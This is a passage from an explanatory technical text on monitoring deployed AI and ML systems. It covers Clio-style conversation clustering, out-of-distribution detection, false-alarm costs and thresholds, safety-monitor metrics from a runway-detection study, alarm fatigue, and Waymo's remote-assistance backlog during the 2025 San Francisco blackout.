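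For each attribute, the software compares the distribution of labels in real use, $P$, with the distribution in the test set, $O$. If $M$ is the average of the two, the Jensen–Shannon distance is

$$d(P,O) = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P \parallel M) + \mathrm{KL}(O \parallel M)}{2 \ln 2}}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(P \parallel M) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{m_i}$$

The distance $d$ is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no label in common. To get the score, the software divides $d$ by the average distance after randomly shuffling the test set's shares among the labels, then subtracts the result from 1. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means the test set is no closer than chance.

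Suppose 60% of real requests are to create a document, 30% to edit one and 10% to translate one. A test set with shares of 70%, 20% and 10% has a distance of 0.10 and a score of 0.74. One with shares of 70%, 30% and 0% has a distance of 0.23 and a score of 0.54. Both test sets put ten percentage points in the wrong category, but the second contains no translations, so it cannot measure how well the assistant translates.

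This method can only count uses that somebody has listed. If the labelling model can't choose a label, it can answer "unknown". A rise in "unknown" answers suggests that the list is incomplete, but doesn't show which uses are missing.

### How Clio groups conversations

To find unlisted uses, developers can group similar conversations first and name the groups afterwards. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude assistant, does this with a system that Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe in *Clio*. It works as follows:

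1. Summarise: a language model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what task the user wanted done. Its instructions are to leave out private details.
2. Group: an embedding model converts each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings have similar lists. The k-means algorithm assigns each list to the nearest of $k$ centres, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats.
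3. Name: a larger language model reads a sample of summaries from each group and writes a title and description.
4. Protect privacy: the software drops groups with too few conversations or accounts. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description contains private information.
5. Organise and inspect: a model arranges the groups in a hierarchy, which analysts can browse by size, language or growth.

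One person in a public dataset asked how to reduce the computing resources needed to fine-tune a language model. Clio put the conversation in a group about language model development, then in a broader one about machine learning, and finally in "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields". That category also included a philosophical question about which everyday concepts are real. An analyst is therefore more likely to notice a new use among the thousands of small groups than in the top-level categories.

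Tamkin and colleagues estimated the cost at $48.81 per 100,000 conversations at 2024 prices, of which $45 was for the summaries.

### How accurate the groups are

Tamkin and colleagues tested the steps separately and together:

- Summaries: reviewers judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate. Most errors were in long conversations with several topics, where the summary left some out.
- Groups: reviewers checked 5,904 assignments and found that about 3% of the conversations in each group didn't clearly belong there.
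- Whole process: Clio placed 94% of 19,476 synthetic conversations in the correct one of 20 categories. Accuracy was above 92% in all 15 languages. On a second set, about harmful or unethical topics, it was 84%.

The 94% figure is weaker evidence that Clio can discover new uses. Claude wrote the synthetic conversations. The researchers gave Clio the 20 correct categories, so it only had to match its small groups to those categories. The categories averaged nearly 1,000 conversations each, so the test didn't show how Clio handles rare uses.

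When Clio created its own top-level categories, most were sensible. But it put many questions about geopolitics in a category about explaining complex topics and fixing technology problems. An analyst looking at the top-level categories could have missed a sudden increase in political questions.

### Uses that were not on the list

Clio found a large group of requests for search-engine keywords, all about the same topic but from many different accounts. Investigators found that the accounts were automated and coordinated, and removed them. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, so a monitor that scored one message at a time would probably not have flagged the accounts.

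Using Clio, Tamkin and colleagues also found that Anthropic's safety classifiers, which are models that flag harmful conversations, often mistakenly flagged descriptions of combat in the game Dungeons & Dragons. They looked for groups of conversations that the classifiers flagged often but another model rated as harmless.

A published list of uses makes it easier to tell whether a use is unlisted. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They sorted the conversations into the 24 categories that OpenAI uses, and also grouped each country's conversations without using a list. The largest group in Pakistan, with 7.2% of conversations, was translation between Urdu and English. Advice on earning money online made up 5.7% of conversations in India and 5.9% in Pakistan, and self-reflection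 made up 5.5% in Brazil.

OpenAI's list already includes translation, so the grouping mainly added which two languages were involved. Online earning is a better example of a use that the list obscures. However, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella recruited participants through a website for paid online tasks, which probably made this use more common in their sample than among ChatGPT users generally.

The share of ChatGPT conversations in which people mainly expressed feelings or reflections had grown. To see whether new users were responsible, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella compared the first and last three active months of 449 people. The share rose by 13.7 percentage points on average, and it rose for 81% of them. An assumption about how people use a product can therefore become outdated even if the users stay the same.

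Anthropic (2026) let three outside research groups design studies using Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations. A Stanford team found that people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, in over half of conversations. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves.

Assumptions about use also transfer poorly between products. In *ShareChat* (2025), 63.3% of messages to Perplexity, an AI search service, were requests for information, compared with 34.2% for ChatGPT. A language model classified the messages, and its labels matched those of human reviewers on 82% of 100 test messages.

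### When the summarising model is wrong

The Stanford result depends on Claude's judgement of which tasks are consequential. Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on questions about a conversation's topic, so its published accuracy figures don't measure the accuracy of that judgement. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns against using those figures to support findings about Claude's behaviour or users' emotions.

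A summarising model usually answers a researcher's question even when the conversation contains no relevant evidence. In Anthropic's example, a researcher asks about each user's attitude to running, and Claude infers from a request for book recommendations that the user prefers to sit still. Claude will also find a problem in every conversation if asked for one. Anthropic recommends allowing an answer such as "nothing notable".

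Even with that option, false reports can outnumber real problems. Suppose 1% of 250,000 conversations contain a serious problem, and the model finds all 2,500 but also wrongly reports one in 5% of the others. It would report 14,875 problems, of which about 17% would be real.

The sizes of the groups are also unreliable, because two runs on the same conversations produce different groups. If "legal advice" grows from 2% to 3% of conversations, the algorithm may just have drawn that group's boundary differently. Anthropic recommends using fixed categories to measure how common a use is, and open-ended groups to understand what those categories contain. Each month, a team could measure the previous month's categories again and separately run a new grouping to look for new ones.

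A badly worded question is hard to detect because the researchers can't read the conversations. The outside groups therefore tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations. WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's conversations, and because of this distribution shift, some questions worked well in testing but produced misleading categories for Claude.

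### Privacy and rare uses

Clio's privacy steps remove most personal details. In a test, about 10% of 5,000 conversations contained private information, compared with 1.5% of their summaries and none of the group descriptions. Privacy researchers at Imperial College London later tried for two weeks to identify users from the outside groups' results and failed. In *Cliopatra*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) dispute that this is enough to show that Clio protects privacy. They recovered medical details from up to 65% of synthetic chats in a local copy of Clio.

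The same protections hide rare uses. Suppose Clio drops groups with fewer than 50 conversations. A use that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would appear about 25 times in a sample of 250,000, so it would disappear or become part of a larger group. A sample of a million would contain about 100 examples, although k-means might still merge them with other conversations. Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially for future outside studies, which will protect users better but make rare uses harder to find. Its internal safety investigations don't apply the minimums, but only a few authorised staff can see the results.

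Differential privacy makes this conflict exact. A method $\mathcal{M}$ is differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ by one conversation and any set of outputs $E$,

$$\Pr[\mathcal{M}(D) \in E] \leq e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[\mathcal{M}(D') \in E] + \delta$$

where $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small numbers chosen in advance. Let $E$ be all outputs that mention a particular new use. If the method would never mention it without one particular conversation, the first term on the right is zero. The chance of mentioning it with that conversation is then at most $\delta$. A method with this guarantee almost never reports a use that occurs only once.

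*Urania* (2025) added differential privacy to the grouping approach. In *Calliope* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026), a language model instead extracts keywords from each conversation. The software adds random noise to the keyword counts, keeps only the keywords with high counts, and has a language model propose topics from them. Calliope matched or outperformed Urania on most measures, especially under strict privacy settings.

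Stricter privacy leaves fewer keywords. If none remain, the model generates topics from its general knowledge. Cohen and colleagues consider this an advantage, since the topics can still be meaningful. But it is a serious weakness for finding unexpected uses, because the list would contain only uses predictable from that knowledge.

### Scoring individual requests

Developers could score each request to flag uses too rare to form a group. The original training data are usually unavailable, so developers can compare new requests with past ones or with examples of the intended use.

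Embedding distance measures how far a request's meaning is from the reference examples, much like the distance scores used for images. Related measures compare whole collections. One of these, MAUVE, is close to 1 for similar collections and close to 0 for very different ones. Seegmiller and Preum (2026) applied it to WildChat in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*. It averaged 0.54 between requests from different periods and 0.05 between requests from different places.

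They then fine-tuned small language models on requests from one period, place or group of users and tested them on another. GPT-4o compared each model's answers with those of a model fine-tuned on data from the test setting. The mismatched models lost 73% of these comparisons on average. An answer can lose by being only slightly worse, so this doesn't mean that accuracy fell by 73%. The result is more relevant to a company that trains a small model on its own users' requests than to the developer of a large general-purpose model.

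Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text. For a text of $n$ tokens (words or parts of words), it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. A list of serial numbers has high perplexity even if the model is meant to process such lists, and a request for medical advice in plain English can have low perplexity even if nobody planned for it.

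*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes a detector that finds unfamiliar messages by comparing a pre-trained model with a version fine-tuned on familiar data. Suppose a customer-service message has a perplexity of 20 under the original model and 8 under the fine-tuned one, while another message has perplexities of 20 and 25. The second is probably outside the intended service, although the original model predicts both equally well. The original model gives a rough estimate of what unfamiliar messages look like, which familiar data alone can't provide.

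Other recent detectors also start from a narrow task. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the example of a news summariser that receives a recipe, though a recipe would be an ordinary request for a general-purpose assistant. The paper's detector uses information from individual tokens and improved detection for summarisation and translation models. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* trains a small additional model on how a language model's internal activations change from layer to layer within a chosen domain.

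As with image classifiers, a high out-of-distribution (OOD) score may reflect a weakness of the model instead of an unfamiliar input. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice of each next token as a classification and applies modified OOD scores to it. The scores detected hallucinations, or false statements, in reasoning tasks with strong accuracy. These scores are therefore more useful for a guard than for discovering new uses.

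### What tool errors reveal

A language model acting as an agent carries out a task over several steps and may call other software. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) lists several things to monitor besides the final answer, including failed tool calls, invalid arguments, repeated loops and unfinished tasks. Checking only the final answer can miss any of the first three, because the agent may still answer correctly.

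If the tool-error rate, the share of calls that fail, rises from 1% to 6% in a week, the tool may have changed the date format it accepts, users may be asking for things it can't do, or a new version of the model may be calling it incorrectly. Engineers can narrow this down by running the same 200 old requests every day with a fixed version of the model. If those requests start to fail, the tool has probably changed. If they still succeed, engineers should look at the new requests and the new model. Counting errors won't catch a tool that returns an outdated price without reporting an error, so they also need to check some of the successful calls.

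Little evidence yet shows how well such monitoring works in practice. Naveed and colleagues reviewed 78 sources that presented a monitoring method or tool for machine-learning systems. Only nine evaluated the method or tool in live use, and 45 included no formal evaluation. For generative AI, most of the evidence came from vendors' claims and other material outside academic journals and conferences.

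## What false alarms cost and where to set thresholds

Suppose a fleet of cars records a million camera frames, and 100 of them show something novel, such as a kind of vehicle missing from the training images. A monitor catches 95% of the novel frames and wrongly flags 1% of the ordinary ones. It therefore raises 95 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Fewer than one alarm in 100 is correct, even though both error rates look small.

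If $\pi$ is the share of frames that are novel, $d$ the share of novel frames the monitor catches and $a$ the share of ordinary frames it flags, Bayes' theorem gives

$$\Pr(\text{novel} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi)a}$$

If one frame in 10,000 is novel ($\pi = 0.0001$) and the monitor flags 95% of novel frames ($d = 0.95$) and 1% of ordinary ones ($a = 0.01$), only 0.94% of its alarms are correct. Over a million frames, catching every novel frame would add only five correct alarms, while halving $a$ would remove about 5,000 false ones. For half the alarms to be correct, the monitor could flag only about one ordinary frame in 10,000.

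A benchmark can hide this problem. If half the test images are novel, 99% of the same monitor's alarms are correct. Collision warnings have the same problem on real roads. Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, note that only a small proportion of warnings precede a near-collision because collisions are so rare, and that earlier warnings would probably bring more false alarms.

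At 30 frames a second, the 100 novel frames might all come from one encounter. Engineers therefore usually care less about frame counts than about how many separate encounters the monitor catches and how many separate false alarms someone has to handle.

### The threshold with the lowest expected cost

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but causes the monitor to miss more novel inputs. The best threshold depends on how common novel inputs are and how serious each kind of error is.

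Let $f_1(s)$ be the probability density of the monitor's score $s$ for novel inputs and $f_0(s)$ the density for ordinary ones. Let $C_M$ be the average cost of a miss and $C_F$ the cost of a false alarm. If the monitor raises an alarm above a threshold $t$, the expected cost per input is

$$C(t) = \pi\, C_M \int_{-\infty}^{t} f_1(s)\,ds + (1-\pi)\, C_F \int_{t}^{\infty} f_0(s)\,ds$$

Raising the threshold slightly increases the first term by $\pi C_M f_1(t)$ and reduces the second by $(1-\pi) C_F f_0(t)$. The cost is lowest where these balance:

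$$\frac{f_1(t)}{f_0(t)} = \frac{(1-\pi)\,C_F}{\pi\, C_M}$$

This assumes that higher scores always make novelty more likely. By Bayes' theorem, the rule is equivalent to raising an alarm whenever

$$\Pr(\text{novel} \mid s) > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}$$

If the loss from a miss ($C_M$) is 99 times the loss from a false alarm, the monitor should raise an alarm when the probability of novelty reaches 1%. Most of its alarms may then be false even though the threshold is correct. The rule applies as stated only when a correct alarm prevents the whole loss and causes none itself, so a designer whose fallback is slow or only partly effective should use a lower $C_M$.

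### Stopping a car and saving a recording

The cost rule shows how far apart the thresholds should be for a guard that stops the car and an instrument that saves a recording. Suppose ordinary frames have normally distributed scores with an average of 0, novel frames have an average of 4, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of about 2.3 then gives the monitor described above, which catches 95% of novel frames and flags 1% of ordinary ones. For these distributions, the threshold with the lowest cost is

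$$t = 2 + \frac{1}{4}\ln\frac{(1-\pi)\,C_F}{\pi\, C_M}$$

The table applies this to the million frames, with invented costs. An unnecessary stop delays passengers and traffic, while an unnecessary recording takes up a little storage.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Best threshold | Novel frames caught | Ordinary frames flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the car | $50 | $5,000 | 3.15 | 80 of 100 | About 800 |
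| Save a recording | $0.01 | $100 | 2.00 | 98 of 100 | About 23,000 |

Stopping the car at the recording threshold would cost about eight times as much as stopping it at 3.15. Saving recordings only at the stopping threshold would cut storage costs by about $220 but lose recordings worth about $1,750.

Storing the 23,000 recordings costs little, but reviewing them would take an engineer about 380 hours at one minute each. The team can save them all and review the highest-scoring ones first, since the top 900 or so contain 80 of the novel frames. It can then check a random sample of the rest. False alarms that reviewers miss can also use up part of a retraining budget.

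These calculations depend on the share of novel frames and the distribution of their scores, and nobody knows either before deployment. If novel frames were ten times as common, the best stopping threshold would fall from 3.15 to about 2.6. A team could start with a loose recording threshold, label the flagged frames and a random sample of all frames, and use the results to revise the stopping threshold.

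Designers of safety systems often start from the harm a miss could do. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* attributes the large number of false alarms in most safety-related workplaces to a "fail-safe approach", in which designers set thresholds very low to miss as few critical events as possible. That is reasonable if a false alarm does almost no harm, but in many systems it does more than the designers allowed for.

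### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

To compare monitors used as guards, researchers need to measure both the errors they catch and the correct answers they discard. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures. When each answer from the model is simply right or wrong, these are shares of all cases:

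- Safety gain: the model was wrong and the monitor rejected its answer.
- Residual hazard: the model was wrong and the monitor let its answer pass.
- Availability cost: the model was right and the monitor rejected its answer.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the model's error rate. If a model is wrong on 20 of 100 images, and a monitor rejects 12 of those and 15 of the 80 it got right, the safety gain is 12%, the residual hazard 8% and the availability cost 15%. A false alarm here is the rejection of a correct answer, even if the input was unfamiliar.

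The original definitions are more general, because errors differ in how much harm they do. A car that fails to detect a pedestrian on the pavement may be in no danger of hitting anyone. Let $R^S_f(x)$ be the total safety score of everything that happens after model $f$ processes input $x$, and let $R^S_{(f,m)}(x)$ be the same total when monitor $m$ can intervene. The safety gain is

$$SG = \int p(x)\left(R^S_{(f,m)}(x) - R^S_f(x)\right)dx$$

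Availability cost has the same form, but measures lost progress towards the system's goal. In this version, safety gain can be negative, because a monitor that makes a car brake hard on a motorway for no reason could cause more harm than it prevents. The simpler version can't capture this because it treats every rejection as safe.

Guerin and colleagues stress that the results apply only to the model and operating conditions tested.

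### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues used the simpler measures to test three monitors on their runway finder. The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways, none of which they had used for training or validation. They counted the network as wrong on an image if it missed the runway or drew a box that didn't match it.

An operational design domain (ODD) monitor first checked whether the aircraft was inside the approach cone. An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor then measured the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges, and rejected the image if any was extreme compared with the training images. After the network ran, a box monitor compared the values in the layer just before its output with those from correct detections in training.

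In the table, the last column is calculated from the published results. All figures are percentages.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Share of rejected images with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | – |
| ODD | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22 |
| OOD | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 21 |
| Box | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 38 |
| ODD and OOD | 7.4 | 12.7 | 27.5 | 21 |
| ODD and box | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 | 27 |
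| OOD and box | 7.1 | 13.1 | 20.2 | 26 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 24 |

With all three monitors, undetected errors fell from 20.2% of images to 10.5%, but the monitors also rejected correct answers on 31.1% of images. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use. They also consider the monitors complementary, because their combined gain is nearly the sum of their individual gains.

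The evidence that the monitors complement each other is weaker than it looks. Together, the three monitors rejected 40.8% of the images, which left errors on 10.5% of all images. Rejecting the same share at random would have left errors on 12.0%, only slightly more. The network was wrong on 17.7% of the images the monitors accepted, compared with 20.2% of all images. Gains from random rejections would also nearly add up, so the fact that the monitors' gains do doesn't show that they found different kinds of error.

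The box monitor was clearly better than chance, since 38% of the images it rejected contained errors. The other two monitors were barely better than chance on this test set. That matters less for the ODD monitor, which is meant to enforce the written conditions. About a fifth of the test images were outside the approach cone, so its alarms on them correctly reported a breach even when the network found the runway. In service, aircraft might leave the cone much less often, and the check would then reduce availability much less.

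### Fog, blur and noise

Dario and colleagues also altered every test image in five ways, each at three strengths, to produce 33,180 more images. Each cell below gives the percentages for mild, medium and strong alterations, mostly rounded to whole numbers.

| Alteration | Errors with no monitor | Errors remaining with OOD monitor | Availability cost of OOD monitor | Errors remaining with box monitor |
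|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 28, 45, 61 | 4, 0.5, 0 | 57, 54, 40 | 22, 32, 40 |
| Defocus blur | 25, 42, 62 | 17, 0, 0 | 27, 58, 38 | 19, 33, 49 |
| Fog | 24, 26, 29 | 15, 6, 1 | 31, 59, 67 | 19, 20, 21 |
| Frosted blur | 27, 39, 41 | 22, 33, 12 | 14, 13, 43 | 22, 33, 32 |
| Random noise | 32, 60, 82 | 0, 0, 0 | 68, 40, 18 | 28, 56, 77 |

The OOD monitor did much better on the altered images than on the unaltered ones, often removing nearly all the errors, but it did this by rejecting nearly every image. In strong fog, the network was right on 71% of images, and the monitor discarded about 94% of those correct answers. With random noise, the availability cost fell from 68% to 18% as the noise got stronger, but only because the network gave fewer correct answers to reject.

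The box monitor was much less sensitive to the alterations. With strong noise, the network was wrong on 82% of images, and the monitor let through errors on 77% of images. Dario and colleagues therefore recommend removing clearly unusual images first and using the box monitor for finer decisions on the rest.

They consider the OOD monitor's high rejection rate acceptable because conditions such as strong fog are relatively rare. If strong fog affected one approach in 100, it would add about 0.7 percentage points to the overall availability cost. The availability cost on ordinary images is 15 points, so a better threshold would help most there.

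Mild and medium frosted blur barely changed the OOD monitor's alarm rate. The monitor rejected 19.1% of unaltered images, 19.6% of those with mild frosting and 19.4% of those with medium frosting. An engineer watching the alarm rate would not have noticed the frosting, although medium frosting nearly doubled the network's error rate.

### More alarms than the threshold should produce

The OOD monitor's 19.1% alarm rate on unaltered images is surprisingly high. Dario and colleagues fitted a smooth curve (a beta distribution) to each of the four image properties in the training data and set limits to exclude the most extreme values, giving 1% as an example.

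If the limits exclude 1% of training images for each property, the monitor should flag at most 4% of similar images. If they exclude 1% at each end, the maximum is 8%. The actual rate was more than twice that. But limits that exclude about 5% per property would produce a rate close to 19% with no shift, so an engineer has to know the exact setting before concluding anything from the rate.

If the limit was 1%, there are several possible explanations:

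- The 79 test runways look different from the 22 training runways, contradicting the assumption that the training runways resemble all the others.
- The test set includes images from outside the approach cone, which the training set didn't.
- The fitted curves describe the extremes of the training data badly, so the monitor would flag too many images even of familiar runways.

Given the published results, the second explanation probably does not account for most of the excess. The ODD monitor rejected 20.5% of images, and the two monitors together rejected 34.9%. The OOD monitor therefore flagged images inside the cone that made up 14.4% of all images and about 18% of those inside the cone. The 18% is nearly the same as the OOD monitor's overall rate.

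Engineers could check the third explanation by running the monitor on new images of the 22 training runways. If it flagged about 4% of these images but 19% of images of new runways, differences between the runways would be the likely cause. If it flagged 19% of both sets, the limits would be wrong.

They should also count alarms by runway. The test set has an average of 28 images per runway, so 15 runways beside the sea could produce nearly all the alarms. That would be evidence about coastal airports but little evidence about the other 64 runways. If the alarms were spread evenly, a difference in how the images were made would be a more likely cause.

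A false-alarm rate measured on familiar data is a prediction that can turn out wrong in deployment. Raising the threshold until the rate returns to 4% restores availability but discards evidence that the operating environment differs from the design. It's better to keep the original threshold for recording alarms and set a separate one for rejecting answers.

### How people respond to frequent false alarms

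So far we have assumed that each false alarm has a fixed cost. But when people have to respond, one false alarm can also affect how they treat the next alarm.

The clearest measurements come from hospitals. For *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 patients in a children's hospital. They called an alarm actionable if it led, or should have led, to treatment or a consultation with another clinician. Of the alarms about patients' conditions, only 12.9% were actionable in intensive care and 1.0% on the general ward.

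They then measured how long nurses took to respond to potentially critical alarms when no clinician was in the room. The table gives the times estimated by their statistical model.

| Nonactionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours | Intensive care | General ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

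This fits the idea of alarm fatigue, in which frequent useless alarms make people slower to respond. But the study was too small to adjust for workload or how ill the patients were, and a nurse with many alarms may also have been busier. *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (Bonafide, Localio and Holmes, 2017), a later study in a children's hospital, again found that under 1% of alarms were actionable and that the average response took over ten minutes.

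Even correct alarms can contribute to alarm fatigue if they require no action. On the general ward, 39% of the alarms correctly described the patient's condition, but nearly all of those needed no action. Similarly, a pilot may learn to ignore an OOD monitor that correctly reports unusual snow on every approach.

A single false alarm can affect how people respond to a later true one. In *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* (Weibull, Norell and colleagues, 2026), 80 drivers in a simulator received three alerts about an approaching emergency vehicle, one of them false. At their first true alert, drivers delayed the vehicle by an average of 1.6 seconds if they had not yet received a false alert and 8.5 seconds if they had. By the third alert, when both groups had received one true and one false alert, the order no longer made a significant difference. Trust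 may therefore recover quickly if true alarms follow, but in the million-frame example a person could receive about 100 false alarms for each true one.

But the evidence on drivers is mixed. Song and Wolfe cite simulator studies in which drivers braked sooner with warnings than without them, even when more than 20% of the warnings were false. False alarms don't make a warning useless, and their effect probably depends on how often they occur and how much effort it takes to respond.

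None of these experiments measured engineers reviewing a monitor's recordings. If engineers behave similarly, a less sensitive monitor could lead to more discoveries. Suppose reviewers recognise half of the novel frames when a monitor catches 95 of them among 10,000 false alarms, and 90% when a less sensitive monitor catches 80 among 800. They would find about 47 novel frames with the first monitor and 72 with the second.

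### The San Francisco blackout

Alarms can overwhelm a response team even when each one is reasonable. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the city, had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. A car could also ask a remote assistance agent to confirm that it was safe to cross, and it waited for the answer before going.

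According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The company had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked during smaller outages. This time, a spike in requests created a backlog.

In a timeline for California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that some traffic signals were dark from noon but that its cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests began to far exceed their usual volume and answers took longer, which left some cars stationary at intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

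Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of Waymo's cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and counted under the regulator's rules as needing outside help. Waymo says not all of these were at dark signals, since some resulted from congestion or other drivers. In over 96% of cases the car eventually continued by itself, and staff or emergency workers had to retrieve the others.

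The delays also affected people outside the cars. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reported that stalled Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires. The Voice of San Francisco reported from a March 2026 hearing that city staff called the company's hotline for emergency workers 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold.

Experts quoted in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) suspected that the blackout had cut the cars' mobile connections. But Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety specialist, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. Waymo's later account of the backlog supports Koopman's view, though Waymo had designed the system to make cars wait for confirmation.

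The requests correctly reported dark signals, but if they were meant to warn that a car couldn't cross safely, many were probably false alarms, because the usual four-way-stop procedure would have been enough. On an ordinary day, an unnecessary request delayed one car by a few seconds, but during the blackout it also delayed every car behind it in the queue.

### Why correlated alarms overwhelm planned capacity

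In its letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026), Waymo says it plans staffing based on how often requests come in by city and time of day, and on projected trips and mileage. Agents normally answer within seconds and then return to a shared pool. In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026).

A shared pool of agents works well when requests are independent. Suppose 800 cars each ask for help once an hour on average, and each answer takes an agent 30 seconds. (These figures are invented.) On average, about 6.7 agents are busy, and a team of 15 is enough more than 99% of the time, because many cars are unlikely to need help at once.

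If $N$ cars each need an agent for a share $q$ of the time, and any two cars' needs have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance in the number needing help at once is

$$\mathrm{Var} = Nq(1-q)\left[1 + (N-1)\rho\right]$$

Here $N = 800$ and $q = 1/120$. With no correlation, the standard deviation is 2.6 cars. A correlation of only 0.05 raises it to 16.5 without changing the average. A company that looks only at average request rates would therefore see no difference between a fleet that 15 agents can support and one that will sometimes overwhelm them.

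Now suppose a blackout makes every car stop for confirmation after every five minutes of driving. The 15 agents can answer 30 requests a minute, so once the queue settles, each of the 800 cars gets an answer every 27 minutes on average, driving for five of those minutes and waiting for the other 22. At any moment, about 650 cars are stationary.

Doubling the team to 30 agents reduces the wait to about eight minutes, and keeping up with the requests would take at least 73 agents. But the agents would keep answering essentially the same question. If one person confirms a blackout in the area and tells all the cars, most of the requests become unnecessary.

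Waymo adopted this approach after the December power outage in San Francisco. It can now mark a region as having a blackout, and Wang (2026) reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that the cars then don't need to contact an agent at dark signals. The company also added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, since a cluster of requests points to a regional power failure, while a single request may concern only a broken light. Some signals were dark five hours before the backlog began, so a fleet-wide count of requests might have given staff time to act.

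The order in which agents answer requests can matter as well. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith notes that some of the stalled cars were blocking others. An agent who answers requests strictly in order may clear a car that still can't move because another Waymo is in front of it. Smith suggests that a poorly managed queue could cause spiralling delays, worse than those from the shortage of agents alone, and that treating each car as independent makes such a jam harder to clear.

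The cost of a false alarm, $C_F$, therefore rises with the number of other cars waiting, so a threshold that is right for one car can be wrong for a fleet. Making cars less cautious when the queue is long would be risky, because the event that caused the queue might also have made the streets more dangerous. Designers need a separate plan for conditions that affect many cars at once, including somewhere safe for cars to wait.

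A plan for one shared condition may not cover another. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Waymo paused its service in the city again in November 2026, after several cars caused traffic jams during a storm. This time the cars couldn't get through flooded streets.

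## Working out which assumption an alarm contradicts

An alarm shows that something differs from what the designers expected, but the same alarm can have several causes. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a website that predicts which customers will leave. A sudden drop in page visits by younger users triggers an alarm. If a marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers has temporarily skewed the traffic, the engineers can wait. If a competitor's sale has changed how younger users behave, they need to retrain the model. If a change in the data format has corrupted the input, they need to repair the software.

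Engineers still do much of this diagnosis by hand. Naveed and colleagues found that software usually detects problems and sends alerts, while people inspect the logs and look for causes. No source in their review monitored every layer of a system, from data preparation to the application that uses the model's answers, so a fault can start in a part that nobody is watching.

### Six causes and how to tell them apart

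For the runway finder, an alarm has six main possible causes, and each concerns a different assumption:

- Sensor fault: a dirty lens blurs the images, although the design assumes a clean one.
- Excluded condition: the aircraft meets fog. This contradicts the safety argument only if fog is more common than the argument assumes.
- Missing condition: glare from a wet runway defeats the network, although the written operational design domain (ODD) permits it.
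- Gap in the training data: the runway is beside the sea, and the 22 training runways don't resemble it.
- Model error: the network misjudges an ordinary image. One such error is expected, but many would contradict the error rate measured in tests.
- Badly set monitor: the limits flag images that are no stranger than the training images, so the assumed false-alarm rate is wrong.

Three results narrow the list: whether the ODD check passed, whether the out-of-distribution (OOD) score was high, and whether there was a sign of model error. That sign could be an alarm from a box monitor or a disagreement with the satellite position. The last column of the table gives the share of Dario and colleagues' 2,212 unaltered test images with each combination, inferred from their published results. Here, a box monitor alarm counts as the sign of error.

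| ODD check | OOD score | Sign of model error | Likeliest cause | Next check | Share of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Ordinary | No | No difference, or one that no monitor measures | Compare a random sample with correct answers | 59% |
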